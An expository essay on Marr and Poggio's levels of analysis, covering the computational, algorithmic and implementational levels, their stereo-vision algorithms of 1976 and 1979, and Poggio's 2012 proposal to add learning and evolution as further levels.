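# Marr and Poggio's levels of analysis, and Poggio's revision of them

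## The levels as Marr and Poggio defined them

Levels of analysis are the different kinds of description needed to understand a system that processes information, such as a brain, a computer or a shop till. The best-known set goes back to *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (1976), a memo of the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) by David Marr, a British neuroscientist, and Tomaso Poggio, an Italian physicist. The set usually has three levels. The computational level describes what a system computes and why. The algorithmic level describes the representations the system uses and the steps by which it turns input into output. The implementational level describes the physical parts, such as neurons or transistors, that carry out those steps. In 2012 Poggio proposed two more levels, one for learning and one for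 evolution.

### From neurons to problems

Marr came to MIT in 1973, after making his name in England with mathematical theories of brain tissue. Poggio worked in Tübingen with the biophysicist Werner Reichardt on how flies steer by sight, and spent three months of 1976 at MIT with Marr. Both men argued against the view, highly regarded at the time, that a full description of the neurons would explain the brain.

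The physiologist Horace Barlow had stated that view most sharply in 1972. In the 1950s he had found cells in the frog's retina that fire hardest when a small dark disc moves back and forth, and a live frog that sees such a disc turns and snaps at it. From results like this, Barlow concluded that an account of how each nerve cell responds to others and influences them is "a complete enough description for functional understanding of the nervous system".

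Marr (1982), in *Vision*, published after his death, admitted that he had once thought the same: "Truth, I also believed, was basically neural". His own work changed his mind. In 1969 he had proposed that the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, is a memory for motor skills in which each of 15 million large cells can learn more than 200 patterns. He came to feel that even if the theory was right, it didn't help anyone program a mechanical arm. Similarly, Charles Gross and colleagues had found cells in monkeys that respond to the sight of a hand, but knowing that these cells exist does not tell a programmer how to detect hands. Much of what follows depends on this demanding standard of understanding, that if we really knew how something worked, we could build it.

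The levels started with research on the fly. In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, Poggio (2012) recalled that he and Reichardt had distinguished cells and circuits, algorithms, and the behaviour of the whole organism. In long discussions in the spring of 1976, Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. Poggio still thought Marr was right in 2012, though by then he wanted closer ties between the levels. The change matters because behaviour itself needs explaining. A chart of how sharply a fly turns to follow a moving spot doesn't show what quantity the fly computes from its retinal image, or why that quantity is a good one for chasing a mate.

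### Four levels, then three

Marr and Poggio's memo of May 1976, published the next year in the *Neurosciences Research Program Bulletin*, describes four levels. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976), a working paper from that August, gives nearly the same summary and adds examples of what belongs at each level. Marr's later book *Vision* has three levels.

| Level in 1976 | Examples | Level in *Vision* |
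|---|---|---|
| Nature of the computation | The theory of the Fourier transform | Computational theory |
| Algorithms that implement the computation | The fast Fourier transform | Representation and algorithm |
| Commitment of an algorithm to particular mechanisms | Adders, multipliers, memories | Hardware implementation |
| Realization of the mechanisms in hardware | Transistors, diodes, neurons, synapses | Hardware implementation |

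The two lower levels of 1976 separate a mechanism from the material it is made of. An adder, for example, is a mechanism that an engineer can make out of transistors or something else. In *Vision*, Marr combines these two levels into one, the physical realization of the algorithm, which includes the brain's anatomy, its synapses, its electrical impulses and the inhibition of one cell by another. He also adds the word "representation" to the middle level.

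Neither Marr nor Poggio seems to have cared much about the number of levels. Marr used two in *Representing Visual Information* (1977), one for what is computed and why and the other for how, and cited the joint paper as his authority. Poggio listed three in *Marr's Approach to Vision* (1981) and warned that they are not "hard and fast divisions". Every version distinguishes the computation from whatever carries it out.

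### A transform and a till

The Fourier transform rewrites a signal as a sum of waves of different frequencies. For a record of N samples x₀ to x_{N−1}, the strength and phase of the wave that completes k cycles over the record come from

X_k = Σ x_n e^(−2πikn/N), summed over n from 0 to N − 1.

That formula, with the theorems about it, belongs to the computational level. It specifies the right output for every input but not the procedure for computing it. Working through the formula term by term takes about N² multiplications, or a million for 1,024 samples. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, gives the same answer by splitting the samples into even-numbered and odd-numbered ones, treating each half the same way, and reusing the partial results. The work then grows only as N log N, or roughly ten thousand multiplications for 1,024 samples.

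Marr pointed out that the choice of procedure depends on the equipment. Someone with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers will use the fast Fourier transform. Someone with a laser and photographic plates can shine the light through a transparency and a lens, and the transform of the picture appears all at once in the lens's focal plane. Marr counted this as a second, parallel algorithm for the same computation. That is a little generous, because it is hard to write down the steps of the optical method without describing what a lens does to light, so the algorithm and the mechanism are almost the same. The computation is still separate from both, which was the point Marr cared about most.

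What the Fourier example lacks is a "why". For that Marr turned to the cash register. What a cash register does is addition, and the theory of addition holds whatever notation the numbers are in. Why it adds, and does not multiply, follows from what shoppers expect of a bill:

- Buying nothing costs nothing, and adding nothing to a purchase leaves its price alone (a + 0 = a).
- The order in which the goods reach the cashier makes no difference (a + b = b + a).
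- Sorting the goods into two piles and paying for each separately makes no difference to the total, because the grouping is irrelevant ((a + b) + c = a + (b + c)).
- Returning an item for a refund brings the spending on it back to zero (a + (−a) = 0).

Marr called these rules constraints and wrote that, by a mathematical theorem, they define addition. They do not quite do so, because a till that combined two prices a and b into the cube root of a³ + b³ would also obey all four rules, though it would charge about $1.26 for two one-dollar items. A fifth rule, that a one-cent item always raises the bill by one cent, excludes this till and leaves addition as the only operation on whole numbers of cents. Adding such a rule is consistent with the method, which is to collect facts about the task until only one operation fits them. In the study of vision, the constraints are general facts about the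 physical world that rule out most of the answers an image alone would permit.

At the algorithmic level, the designer of the till has to choose a notation and a procedure. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Each notation makes some facts easy to see and others hard. Powers of ten are obvious in Arabic numerals and powers of two in binary, while Roman numerals make multiplication difficult. With Arabic numerals, the usual procedure for addition is to add the rightmost digits first and carry when a sum exceeds nine. A child with a pencil may follow the same procedure as the till, but they differ at the implementational level because the child uses a hand and a nervous system and the till uses wires and transistors.

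### Why start with the problem

Marr and Poggio based their case for the computational level on three claims: the problem to be solved determines the nature of the computation, the available hardware determines which mechanisms the system uses, and the algorithm depends on both the problem and the mechanisms.

A researcher who studies only neurons therefore has at best half of what determines the algorithm, and cannot tell which features of a circuit serve the task. Marr argued in 1977 that nobody can seriously start designing an algorithm before knowing what it is supposed to do. In *Vision* he compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. The shapes of feathers and wings make sense only after one understands aerodynamics.

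But if the algorithm also depends on the mechanisms, a researcher who knows only the problem also has only half of what is needed. Marr needed a further premise to give the computational level priority. He stated in both 1976 and 1982 that the computations underlying perception depend more on the problems to be solved than on the hardware that solves them, but he offered little direct evidence for this. Marr and Poggio also described the priority differently. Marr called the computational level both the most neglected and the most important, whereas Poggio wrote in 1981 that Marr had stressed it because others neglected it, not because it mattered most.

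Critics challenged the extra premise. Churchland, Koch and Sejnowski (1988) argued in *What Is Computational Neuroscience?* that the space of possible computations is so vast that psychology and engineering sense cannot narrow it down without evidence from the brain. They added that evolution modifies existing structures and cannot start afresh, so the brain's way of judging depth with two eyes may look nothing like an engineer's. Depth perception is also part of a larger system for moving about and staying alive, so an analyst who treats it as a separate device may set the wrong problem. This objection challenges the confidence that a theorist can identify the brain's problem without studying the brain, but not the three claims of 1976.

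### Nearly independent

Marr and Poggio deliberately called their levels only "nearly independent". Many algorithms can perform the same computation, and many devices can run the same algorithm, but they also held that the choice of algorithm depends on both the problem and the mechanisms. Marr gave a physical reason why different algorithms should suit brains and computers. A conventional computer has about as many connections as logic gates, while a brain has roughly ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, because biological wires take few resources to make and grow in three dimensions. Procedures that do many things at once therefore suit a brain better.

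*Vision* ends with an imaginary conversation in which a sceptic asks whether the levels are really independent. Marr answers "Not really", but adds that the computational theory is "rather independent" of the other two. The sceptic then asks what happens if there are two theories of a process and the brain uses the worse one because neurons cannot easily carry out the better. Marr concedes that this has probably happened already. Berthold Horn had worked out equations that recover the shape of a surface from its shading. A computer can solve them in simple cases, but people are poor at the task and may rely on crude assumptions that often fail. Marr still thought Horn's analysis was useful background for finding the cruder method. The concession is a large one, because if he was right about shading, the hardware helps determine which computation the brain performs. Churchland and colleagues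 would argue something close to this six years later.

Loose coupling also helps to decide what sort of explanation a phenomenon needs. The afterimage that people see after staring at a light bulb has a mainly physical explanation. So does the ability to match any colour by mixing three primaries, which follows mostly from the eye's having three types of cone. But the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations, needs more than a physical explanation. Some network in the brain presumably has two stable states, but few people would accept an explanation that left out the two solid objects that the drawing fits equally well.

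### What belongs at the computational level

Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, insist that Marr's levels are levels of analysis, which differ from what philosophers call levels of organization. Levels of organization are ordered by size, from molecules to cells, circuits and whole brains, whereas all three of Marr's levels apply to the same object at the same scale. Marr illustrated this with a formula for filtering an image, a slice of retina that he believed performs roughly that operation, and a silicon chip built to perform it. The retina is not a component of the formula. Marr did invite confusion between the two kinds of level, because he liked to introduce his own with the example of a gas, whose temperature and pressure nobody describes particle by particle. That example does contrast a whole with its parts.

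Scholars disagree more about what the computational level contains. On one reading, which Bechtel and Shagrir attribute to the philosopher Frances Egan, it is a formal theory that mainly specifies the mathematical function a system computes. Bechtel and Shagrir think this reading leaves out half of the level, because Marr asked both what a device does and why. They take the "why" to be a link between the function and the system's surroundings.

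Their example is a network in the brainstem that helps to control the eyes. It receives signals that encode eye velocity and produces signals that encode eye position. The function it computes is integration, the mathematical operation of adding up a rate of change over time. That is the "what". The "why" is that real eyes obey the same relation:

position now = starting position + the integral of velocity since then.

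The signals in the network are related to each other in the same way as the eye's velocity and position, so integration sends the eye to the right place, while multiplication or factorization would not. Theorists saw that the network turned velocity signals into position signals, and because they knew that position is the integral of velocity, they inferred that the network must integrate.

Bechtel and Shagrir acknowledge that Marr never explicitly discussed a match of structure between brain and world, so they reconstructed this part of their reading from his theories of edge detection and stereo vision. Egan's reading has some support in *Vision*, where Marr says that his filtering formula is, from a computational point of view, a precise specification of what the retina does. But his cash register example is strong evidence against it, because he called the question of why the register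 adds "the other half" of the explanation at this level and answered it with facts about shopping.

The two readings differ on whether a ship's instrument that calculates distance travelled from speed has the same computational theory as the brainstem network. Both integrate. If only the function counts, they have the same theory. If the "why" counts too, their theories are only partly the same, and a researcher who has correctly worked out the function a group of neurons computes still has to look outside the brain for the "why".

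## The stereo algorithm, worked through the levels

Marr and Poggio's test case was stereo vision, the ability to judge depth by comparing what the two eyes see. The eyes view a scene from slightly different places, so objects at different distances shift by different amounts between the two images. A point's disparity is the difference between its positions in the two images, and it can be used to estimate depth. In *Cooperative Computation of Stereo Disparity* (1976), Marr and Poggio divided measuring disparity into three steps: pick a point on a surface in one image, find the same point in the other image, and measure the disparity between them. Shining a spot of light on the surface would make the first two steps trivial. Without the spot, the hard part is finding the same point in the other image, which vision researchers call the correspondence problem.

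### Sixteen matches, twelve of them false

Random-dot stereograms, which Béla Julesz introduced in 1960, isolate the problem. To make one, an experimenter prints the same square of random dots twice and shifts a patch of dots sideways in one copy. Either copy alone looks like noise, but a viewer who sees one copy with each eye sees the patch floating in front of the background or behind it. The brain must therefore be able to match the dots without first recognising a shape in either picture.

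Suppose each eye sees a row of four identical dots. Any dot seen by the left eye could match any dot seen by the right, which gives 16 possible matches. Only four are correct, and the other 12 are "false targets". A real stereogram has thousands of dots and far more false targets, yet most people see the hidden patch.

### Two facts about the world

Nothing in the two images rules out the false targets, so Marr and Poggio looked for constraints in the physical world. They used two. A point on a surface has only one position at any one time. And matter is cohesive: it comes in separate objects, whose surfaces are generally smooth compared with their distance from the viewer. Each fact gives a rule for matching:

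- **Uniqueness.** Each item in an image gets at most one disparity.
- **Continuity.** Disparity varies smoothly almost everywhere, because the edges of objects, where depth jumps, take up only a small part of an image.

Uniqueness alone leaves 24 ways to pair the four dots. One pairs the leftmost dot in one eye with the rightmost dot in the other, and so on inwards, which would look like a line of dots receding from the viewer. Marr wrote in *Vision* that nobody ever sees this. Continuity favours the pairing that puts all four dots at about the same depth.

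The rules hold only for items that correspond to definite places on a surface. In Marr and Poggio's counterexample, a goldfish in a bowl, a point in the image may receive light from both the fish and the glass, so its brightness doesn't correspond to a single place. But a sharp change in brightness usually comes from only one of them, so a stereo system should match edges, line ends and similar features.

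In *Vision*, Marr also argued that the rules are sufficient to determine the answer, provided that black dots match only black dots. Let ν be the fraction of positions that hold a dot. At the correct disparity, every dot has a match, so possible matches also have density ν. At a wrong disparity, matches occur only when unrelated dots coincide by chance, so their density is ν². If half the positions hold dots, the two densities are 0.5 and 0.25. Where a surface keeps roughly the same disparity over a large enough area, the correct matches outnumber the false ones, and the uniqueness rule then eliminates the false ones. The argument requires a dot density of at least about 2%. Marr thought the essence of a computational theory was an argument of this kind, which shows that the assumptions are true of the world and sufficient for the task.

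### A network of possible matches

Marr and Poggio turned the two rules into a cooperative algorithm, a procedure in which many simple units repeatedly excite and inhibit their neighbours until they reach a consistent overall answer. Their network has one node for every combination of position and disparity. Each node stands for one possible match between a place in the left image and a place in the right. Its value is 1 if the match is currently accepted and 0 if not.

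The connections between nodes implement the rules. Nodes with the same disparity form a layer, and neighbours within a layer excite each other, which implements continuity. Nodes that use the same place in one eye's image lie on a single line of sight from that eye, and they inhibit each other, which implements uniqueness.

At the start, every node where two dots could match is set to 1, false targets included. All the nodes then update together, over and over, by the rule that Marr and Poggio gave:

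C_{t+1}(x, y, d) = σ[ Σ_S C_t(x′, y′, d′) − ε Σ_O C_t(x′, y′, d′) + C_0(x, y, d) ]

- C_t(x, y, d) is the state, 0 or 1, of the node at position (x, y) and disparity d after t updates.
- S is the node's excitatory neighbourhood, a disc of nearby nodes in the same layer, and Σ_S adds up their states.
- O is its inhibitory neighbourhood, the other nodes on its two lines of sight, and Σ_O adds up their states.
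- The primed letters x′, y′ and d′ run over the nodes in each neighbourhood.
- ε is the inhibition constant, which sets how much one active rival counts against one active supporter.
- C_0(x, y, d) is the node's starting state. The network works without this term but settles faster with it.
- σ is a threshold function, which gives 1 if the total in the brackets exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise.

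In their tests, Marr and Poggio set the threshold to 3.0 and ε to 2.0. Suppose that partway through a run, a correct match has 10 active supporters and 3 active rivals, and a false match has 5 of each (these counts are invented for illustration). Both matches started at 1.

| | Supporters | Rivals × 2.0 | Starting state | Total | New state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct match | 10 | 6 | 1 | 10 − 6 + 1 = 5 | 1 |
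| False match | 5 | 10 | 1 | 5 − 10 + 1 = −4 | 0 |

The false match switches off, and at the next update it no longer inhibits the correct matches on its lines of sight.

One update is not enough, however. A disc five nodes across holds about 20 neighbours, so a correct match in a half-filled stereogram begins with about 10 supporters. With seven layers it also has 12 possible rivals, about half of them active, and its total is 10 − 12 + 1 = −1. On this rough count, a typical correct match switches off at the first update, then recovers because of the gaps between the dots. Where both images are blank, no match is possible along either line of sight, so a node there has no active rivals and its neighbours switch it on. These nodes are twice as common in the correct layer as in a wrong one, and at the next update they support the correct matches around them.

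### How well it worked

Marr and Poggio simulated a network with seven disparity layers, from −3 to +3 dots, and excitatory neighbourhoods five nodes across. They gave it a stereogram that had half its positions filled and hid a stepped shape like an upside-down wedding cake. The network's starting state was a jumble, but after 14 iterations it had recovered the steps.

The same settings worked for densities down to somewhat below 10%, though the network settled more slowly as density fell. It probably struggled because, at 5% density, a disc of 20 neighbours contains only about one correct match, too few to reach a threshold of 3.0 even with no rivals. When Marr and Poggio let the threshold adjust to the number of active nodes, the network solved a 5% stereogram too. It also filled in the empty areas between the dots, as people do, but people see cleaner edges.

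In other tests, the network recovered a circle, an octagon and a triangle, and kept the circle distinct from the octagon. In one stereogram, the two images matched at the border of a square but gradually became unrelated towards its centre. The centre shimmers to a human viewer, and the network never settled there. In a pattern of circles of different sizes, the smallest circle the network could resolve was larger at greater disparities.

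All of these inputs were dots whose positions were given to the program in advance. Marr and Poggio had skipped the delicate work of extracting edges from real pictures, and they conceded that this limited the algorithm's practical use.

Mathematical analysis, as well as successful runs, supported Marr and Poggio's confidence in the algorithm. Their 1976 paper reported a combinatorial analysis in which the network converged on random-dot stereograms for a fairly wide range of settings, and no state that broke the two rules was stable. *Analysis of a Cooperative Stereo Algorithm* (Marr, Palm and Poggio, 1978) added a probabilistic analysis of convergence and of the conditions for a stable solution. It satisfactorily explained the network's long-run behaviour only for suitable settings and ways of loading the input. This work does not prove that the network always finds the right answer, and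 it covers artificial stereograms, not ordinary scenes.

Marr compared the network with its rivals and concluded that without a correct computational theory, an algorithm would "almost certainly be wrong". Parvati Dev had published a similar network in 1975, but in hers the inhibition ran straight out from the viewer, midway between the two lines of sight. That amounts to assuming that a viewer sees only one surface in any direction, which is false for someone who can see both the surface and the bottom of a shallow lake. The correct assumption is that each visible mark lies on only one surface. Marr blamed the error on the lack of a computational theory.

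The lake shows that Dev's rule misdescribes the world, but Marr's conclusion about algorithms is too strong. *Stereopsis without correspondence* (Read, 2023) describes a recent stereo system, built on chips that imitate neurons, whose inhibition runs in the same direction as Dev's, so an algorithm can apparently be useful even when its rule is only roughly true.

### From the network to the brain

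At the implementational level, the 1976 paper offered predictions and no findings. If the brain uses such a network, Marr and Poggio wrote, physiologists should find:

- many neurons, each sharply tuned to one disparity and fairly indifferent to what kind of feature it matches
- an arrangement of these neurons into layers, stripes or columns by disparity
- mutual excitation within each layer
- mutual inhibition between layers along the two lines of sight.

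Marr and Poggio wrote that the relevance of cooperative algorithms to early visual processing "remains an open question". The main alternative was that the brain has only three broad pools of neurons: one for points nearer than the place where the eyes are aimed, one for points farther away and one for points at about the same distance. With so few pools, false targets would be much less of a problem, but the eyes would have to sweep their point of convergence across a surface to see its depth. Marr and Poggio thought that only physiology could settle the matter.

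### A second algorithm for the same problem

Three years later they proposed a quite different procedure. Marr and Poggio (1979), in *A computational theory of human stereo vision*, kept both physical facts and both matching rules, in almost the same words, but meant the new algorithm specifically as an account of human vision. Several findings had counted against the network:

- Eye movements matter. When experimenters hold the images still on the retina, people can fuse them only over a small range of disparities, about 6 to 18 minutes of arc (a minute is a sixtieth of a degree). A network with many layers should not need eye movements at all.
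- People can still fuse a stereogram when one image is badly out of focus, which suggests that the brain matches coarse and fine detail separately. Some people also tolerate a 15% enlargement of one image.
- Whitman Richards had found people who were blind to near disparities only, or to far disparities only, as one would expect if the brain used a few broad pools.

Most of this evidence was available before 1976. According to Marr, everyone had searched for a cooperative algorithm because of an experiment that Derek Fender and Julesz published in 1967. Once a viewer had fused two images, the experimenters could pull them about two degrees apart before the fusion broke, but then had to bring them back to within 6 to 14 minutes of arc before the viewer could fuse them again. Cooperative systems in physics also depend on their past states in this way. Marr later judged the search "not very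 sensibly" motivated. Matching worked only within about a third of a degree, so the two-degree effect was more likely to come from a memory that held the result, as Fender and Julesz had suggested.

The 1979 algorithm has five steps:

1. Filter each image at several orientations and four levels of coarseness.
2. Find the zero-crossings, the places where the filtered signal changes sign. These roughly mark edges. Find the ends of lines as well.
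3. Match zero-crossings of the same sign and orientation, separately for each filter size and over a small range of disparities.
4. Use the coarse matches to turn the eyes inwards or outwards, which brings the fine details of the two images close enough together to match.
5. Store the results in a memory, which Marr called the 2½-D sketch, that holds the depth and slant of the visible surfaces.

Step 3 largely avoids the false targets that the network had to eliminate. A filter with a central region of width w removes finer detail, so zero-crossings of the same sign seldom lie close together. Marr and Poggio calculated that the chance of finding another within a distance w of the first is below about 5%. If the search extends only w/2 to either side, about 95% of the matches are therefore correct with no further work. If it extends w to either side, about half the matches are unambiguous.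 Most of the others have one near and one far candidate, and the neighbouring matches can be used to choose between them.

The share of zero-crossings that find a partner shows whether the search is in the right place. With the narrower search, nearly all of them find one if the true disparity is in range, but only about 40% do so by chance if it is not. The drawback is that a coarse filter covers a wide range of depths imprecisely and a fine filter covers a narrow range precisely, so the eyes have to move.

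Eric Grimson programmed the algorithm at MIT. On a half-filled random-dot stereogram, with three filter sizes, it mismatched fewer than 0.1% of the points, and every mismatch was at the edges of the hidden square. Marr and Poggio reported that it also seemed reliable on natural images, whereas nobody had shown that any of the cooperative models worked on them. They concluded that matching does not require cooperation, though the brain might still use some. They wrote that something like the 1976 network could run within each filter size if people turned out to fuse disparities well beyond w.

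The two algorithms also use the uniqueness rule differently. The network enforces it through inhibition, while the 1979 procedure assumes it and accepts any match that looks unique from either eye. Oliver Braddick made stereograms in which each dot in one image had two partners in the other, which two real surfaces could hardly produce. Viewers saw two planes, one behind the other, and Grimson's program also recovered both. The network's inhibition should have suppressed one of the two matches, so this result favours the later algorithm.

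### What physiologists found

Later evidence supports parts of both proposals. Neurons tuned to disparity first appear in the primary visual cortex (V1), where cells first receive signals from both eyes. The standard description of these neurons is the energy model, which Izumi Ohzawa, Gregory DeAngelis and Ralph Freeman published in 1990. Each basic unit filters a small patch of each eye's image, adds the two results and squares the sum. Ohzawa (1998), in *Mechanisms of stereoscopic vision*, concluded that the way V1 cells respond to random-dot stereograms makes the correspondence problem much simpler.

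The brain seems to finish the matching somewhere after V1, though. The encyclopedia entry *Stereo Vision, Models of* describes the evidence, which comes from stereograms in which one eye's image is a photographic negative of the other. Viewers see almost no depth in them. V1 cells still respond to their disparity, though more weakly and with the preference reversed, whereas cells in the inferotemporal cortex, further along the visual pathway, do not.

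Read explains that current models usually assume many cells for each direction of sight, each tuned to a different disparity, which is closer to the layers of 1976 than to three pools. Something like the network's long-range interactions also seems to occur, but not only in V1. When a viewer looks at a striped pattern shifted by exactly one stripe, V1 cells signal several depths at once, yet the viewer sees only the depth given by the pattern's edges. But people also seem to have two forms of stereo vision, which resembles the 1979 theory: a coarse form that works over a wide range and may exist mainly to aim the eyes, and a fine form that works over a narrow range.

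Marr and Poggio thus kept their computational theory, including the constraints of uniqueness and continuity, when they replaced their first algorithm, the network, as an explanation of human vision. Read still describes primates and stereo programs as solving the same correspondence problem at Marr's computational level. But Marr and Poggio could not infer from the theory which algorithm the brain uses. For that they needed experiments on eye movements, blurred images and stereo-blind people, much as Churchland and colleagues would have expected.

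Engineers have used the network itself. *Event-based Stereo Depth Estimation* (2024), a survey of cameras that report changes in brightness as they happen, traces cooperative stereo on such sensors to work by Misha Mahowald and Tobi Delbruck in 1989. *A spiking neural network model of 3D perception* adapts the 1976 design to artificial neurons that communicate in brief pulses, and checks its simulations on a custom chip. The algorithm suits hardware in which many simple units work in parallel, whether or not it is a good theory of the brain.

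The computational theory may not apply to stereo vision in insects. A praying mantis uses stereo vision to strike at prey about 2 to 7 centimetres away, and Read argues that it probably never solves the correspondence problem. In her simulations, a single neuron with input from both eyes could trigger strikes at suitable distances without any map of depth. Marr and Poggio's theory explains how to recover the depth of a whole scene, but a mantis may only need to know whether its prey is within reach.

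## Learning and evolution as further levels

Marr and Poggio wrote the rules of uniqueness and continuity into their stereo network by hand. They didn't explain how a brain comes to follow such rules, whether by learning them in infancy or by inheriting them. When Poggio revised the framework in the journal *Perception* in 2012, he proposed reconnecting the levels, which researchers had come to treat as separate, and adding learning and evolution above the computational level. Poggio called the absence of learning from *Vision* a "surprising omission", because Marr had started his career with theories of how the cerebellum, the hippocampus and the neocortex store associations.

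### The revised list

From the top down, Poggio's levels are now:

1. Evolution
2. Learning and development
3. Computation
4. Algorithms
5. Wetware, hardware, circuits and components

The learning level explains how an individual system acquires its computations from experience, and the evolution level explains how a species came to have its learning algorithms and built-in assumptions.

The call to reconnect the levels came from the fly research. Poggio and Reichardt had held that discoveries at a higher level help researchers ask the right questions at lower levels, and that researchers must study a nervous system at all levels at once. Poggio recalled that this idea "almost disappeared" when he and Marr wrote their joint paper. In *Vision*, Marr stressed the opposite lesson, that a software engineer can work without knowing the hardware in detail.

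By 2012 Poggio wanted a theory of vision to make testable predictions about the computation, the algorithm and the biophysics. He also wanted it to describe how circuits and cells learn from what a young animal sees and, ideally, to suggest how evolution could have produced them. He admitted that this was "a tall order for any model".

### The case for learning

Poggio's argument for the learning level starts from his suggestion that a description of a learning algorithm and its prior assumptions may be deeper and more useful than a description of what the system has learned. One procedure might produce a recogniser of faces, of cars or of handwriting, depending on the examples. A description of that procedure covers all three recognisers, which would otherwise need separate descriptions. But it isn't enough to predict which two faces a particular recogniser will confuse.

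Poggio then argued that people who know how to train a machine to recognise objects can build one without knowing which algorithm or constraints it ends up using. Marr had held that if we really knew how something worked, we could build it. Poggio concluded that being able to build something no longer proves that anyone knows how it works.

Poggio's examples of success were Deep Blue, Watson, Siri and Mobileye's driver-assistance system. Deep Blue is an odd choice, because it won at chess mainly through fast search and an evaluation function its engineers tuned largely by hand. Poggio described a better example in a 2026 podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 229 Tomaso Poggio*. In the late 1990s, his group trained a pedestrian detector for a Mercedes test car on about 200 examples. It worked well by the scientific standards of the day, but made roughly three errors every ten seconds.

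The remaining premise is that the meaning of "understanding" changes as a science develops. Molecular biologists once thought they understood a disease when they had identified the gene responsible. Now they know that genes usually belong to complicated networks of chemical reactions, and they expect an explanation to cover the network. Poggio thought the computational level had brought a similar change in 1976 by adding a new frame of mind to those of physicists and electronic engineers. He expected learning to bring the next change.

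The genetics example supports Poggio less than he thought, because biologists came to demand more detail about mechanisms, whereas a scientist who accepts a training procedure in place of an algorithm demands less. Poggio reported that some researchers treat an understanding of learning as an adequate explanation by itself, but he didn't go that far. He wrote that the idea that one can solve vision without a computational or algorithmic understanding was often an oversimplification, though "not completely far off". He still thought that full understanding required every level, and so the combined knowledge of a physicist, a chemist, a computer scientist, a machine learning specialist and an evolutionist.

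### A hundred million views of one object

Poggio also tried to show what a theory of learning could explain about the brain. People and animals learn from very few examples, and the visual cortex processes images in many stages. The learning theory of the time explained neither fact. Its standard algorithms corresponded to single-layer networks, and it gave no general reason to prefer more layers.

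Poggio looked for the reason in sample complexity, the number of examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. To estimate how many different images one object can produce, he assumed a visual field of about 10 degrees and a resolution of a few minutes of arc.

| Source of variation | Distinguishable images |
|---|---|
| Position in the visual field | more than 10³ |
| Rotation in depth | more than 10³ |
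| Rotation in the image plane | more than 10 |
| Size | more than 10 |
| All combined | at least 10⁸ |

The figure for position is a conservative estimate. Ten degrees is 600 minutes of arc, so steps of 5 minutes give 120 positions across and 120 down, or 14,400 in all. By contrast, Poggio doubted that people can distinguish more than 10² to 10³ types of dog. Changes of viewpoint therefore produce at least 100,000 times as many images as differences of type do, so a system that could ignore viewpoint would avoid most of the difficulty.

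A program can identify a face by finding the most similar image in its memory. If it compares raw images, it may need about 10⁸ examples, one for each view. If it first converts each image into a signature that stays the same when the viewpoint changes, one example per person is enough, as long as the signatures of different people differ by more than the noise.

A brain could learn to compute such signatures without a teacher. Objects move continuously, so images close together in time usually show the same object, and a young animal can learn which changes to ignore by watching. Poggio concluded that the main job of the ventral stream, the brain's pathway for recognising objects, is to learn image transformations during development and discount them in adult vision. He also predicted that the tuning of neurons along the pathway would depend on the statistics of the transformations they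 had experienced.

This is the essay's best argument for reconnecting the levels. Poggio began with a problem about learning, inferred from it what the ventral stream computes, proposed a representation, and ended with a prediction about neurons.

The drop from 10⁸ examples to one is an idealisation, however. Neighbouring views look alike, so a program that fills in the gaps between stored images needs far fewer than 10⁸. The count of one also excludes the viewing needed to learn the signature, although a learner does this only once and can then use the signature for every new face. The mathematical result that Poggio cited covers affine transformations of a flat image, such as shifts, rotations in the plane and changes of size. By his figures, these account for a factor of about 10⁵. The other 10³ comes from rotation in depth, which can bring new surfaces into view.

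### The case for evolution

A learning algorithm needs an explanation too. Poggio argued that good algorithms alone cannot explain how effectively people and many animals learn. He thought they must also start with "a huge platform of knowledge and priors", where priors are assumptions a learner has before it sees any data. He identified these priors with Marr's constraints. Marr and Poggio had found the constraints in their stereo work by thinking about surfaces, but in the revised framework evolution "discovered" them, and animals benefit from them from birth.

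Poggio extended the engineering argument to evolution, claiming that anyone who knew how to evolve learning machines could obtain one without understanding its learning algorithm. In 2012 this was much more speculative than the corresponding claim about training. He ended the discussion by asking whether the ability to learn evolved from simple associative reflexes and memories, through the addition of operations such as combining one memory with another. He was still working on this question when *Associative Memory as the Core of Intelligence in Technology and Evolution* (Poggio, 2026) traced a line from the simplest reflexes to modern AI.

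The argument shows that some assumptions must come before an individual's learning, but not that one must know the history of those assumptions to understand them. The continuity rule works because surfaces are mostly smooth, however the brain acquired the rule. History matters more where the brain uses an inferior method, as Marr suspected it does for shape from shading, because the demands of the task don't explain why the brain uses that method.

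Poggio (2021) gave evolution a further role in *From Marr's Vision to the Problem of Human Intelligence*, a preface to a Chinese translation of *Vision*. He thought there were many, probably infinitely many, forms of intelligence, so engineers are unlikely to reproduce the human form unless they know all the constraints under which it evolved. Current networks learn from huge amounts of human-produced data, which evolution could not have used.

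### Nishihara's and Leibo's objections

Poggio printed two objections from colleagues at the end of the 2012 essay. Keith Nishihara, who had worked with Marr on the recognition of shapes, pointed out that one can ask Marr's questions about learning itself. There is a mathematics of learning, there are particular learning algorithms, and there are mechanisms in the brain that carry them out. He therefore put learning beside vision instead of above it:

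| | Vision module | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Computational theory | Theory of stereo or shape recognition | Mathematics of learning |
| Algorithm | Matching algorithm based on channels | Particular learning algorithms |
| Mechanism | Filtering and correlation in the cortex | Learning mechanisms in the cortex |

Joel Leibo, a collaborator of Poggio's, asked whether evolution isn't "just a specific learning algorithm". If learning and evolution differ only in their algorithms, the difference between them belongs at the algorithmic level. He also couldn't see how anyone could completely describe a complex system at either of the new levels. He thought adding them would radically change the meaning of "level".

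In reply, Poggio conceded that any complete list of levels is arbitrary, as most taxonomies are, and that his colleagues' alternatives might be logically better. He reminded readers that he and Marr had started with four levels. His aim was to capture what scientists now mean by understanding intelligence. He added that "at least since Goedel" we have to accept some personal taste and inconsistency in such taxonomies, but Gödel's theorems are about what formal systems can prove and have no bearing on how to sort explanations.

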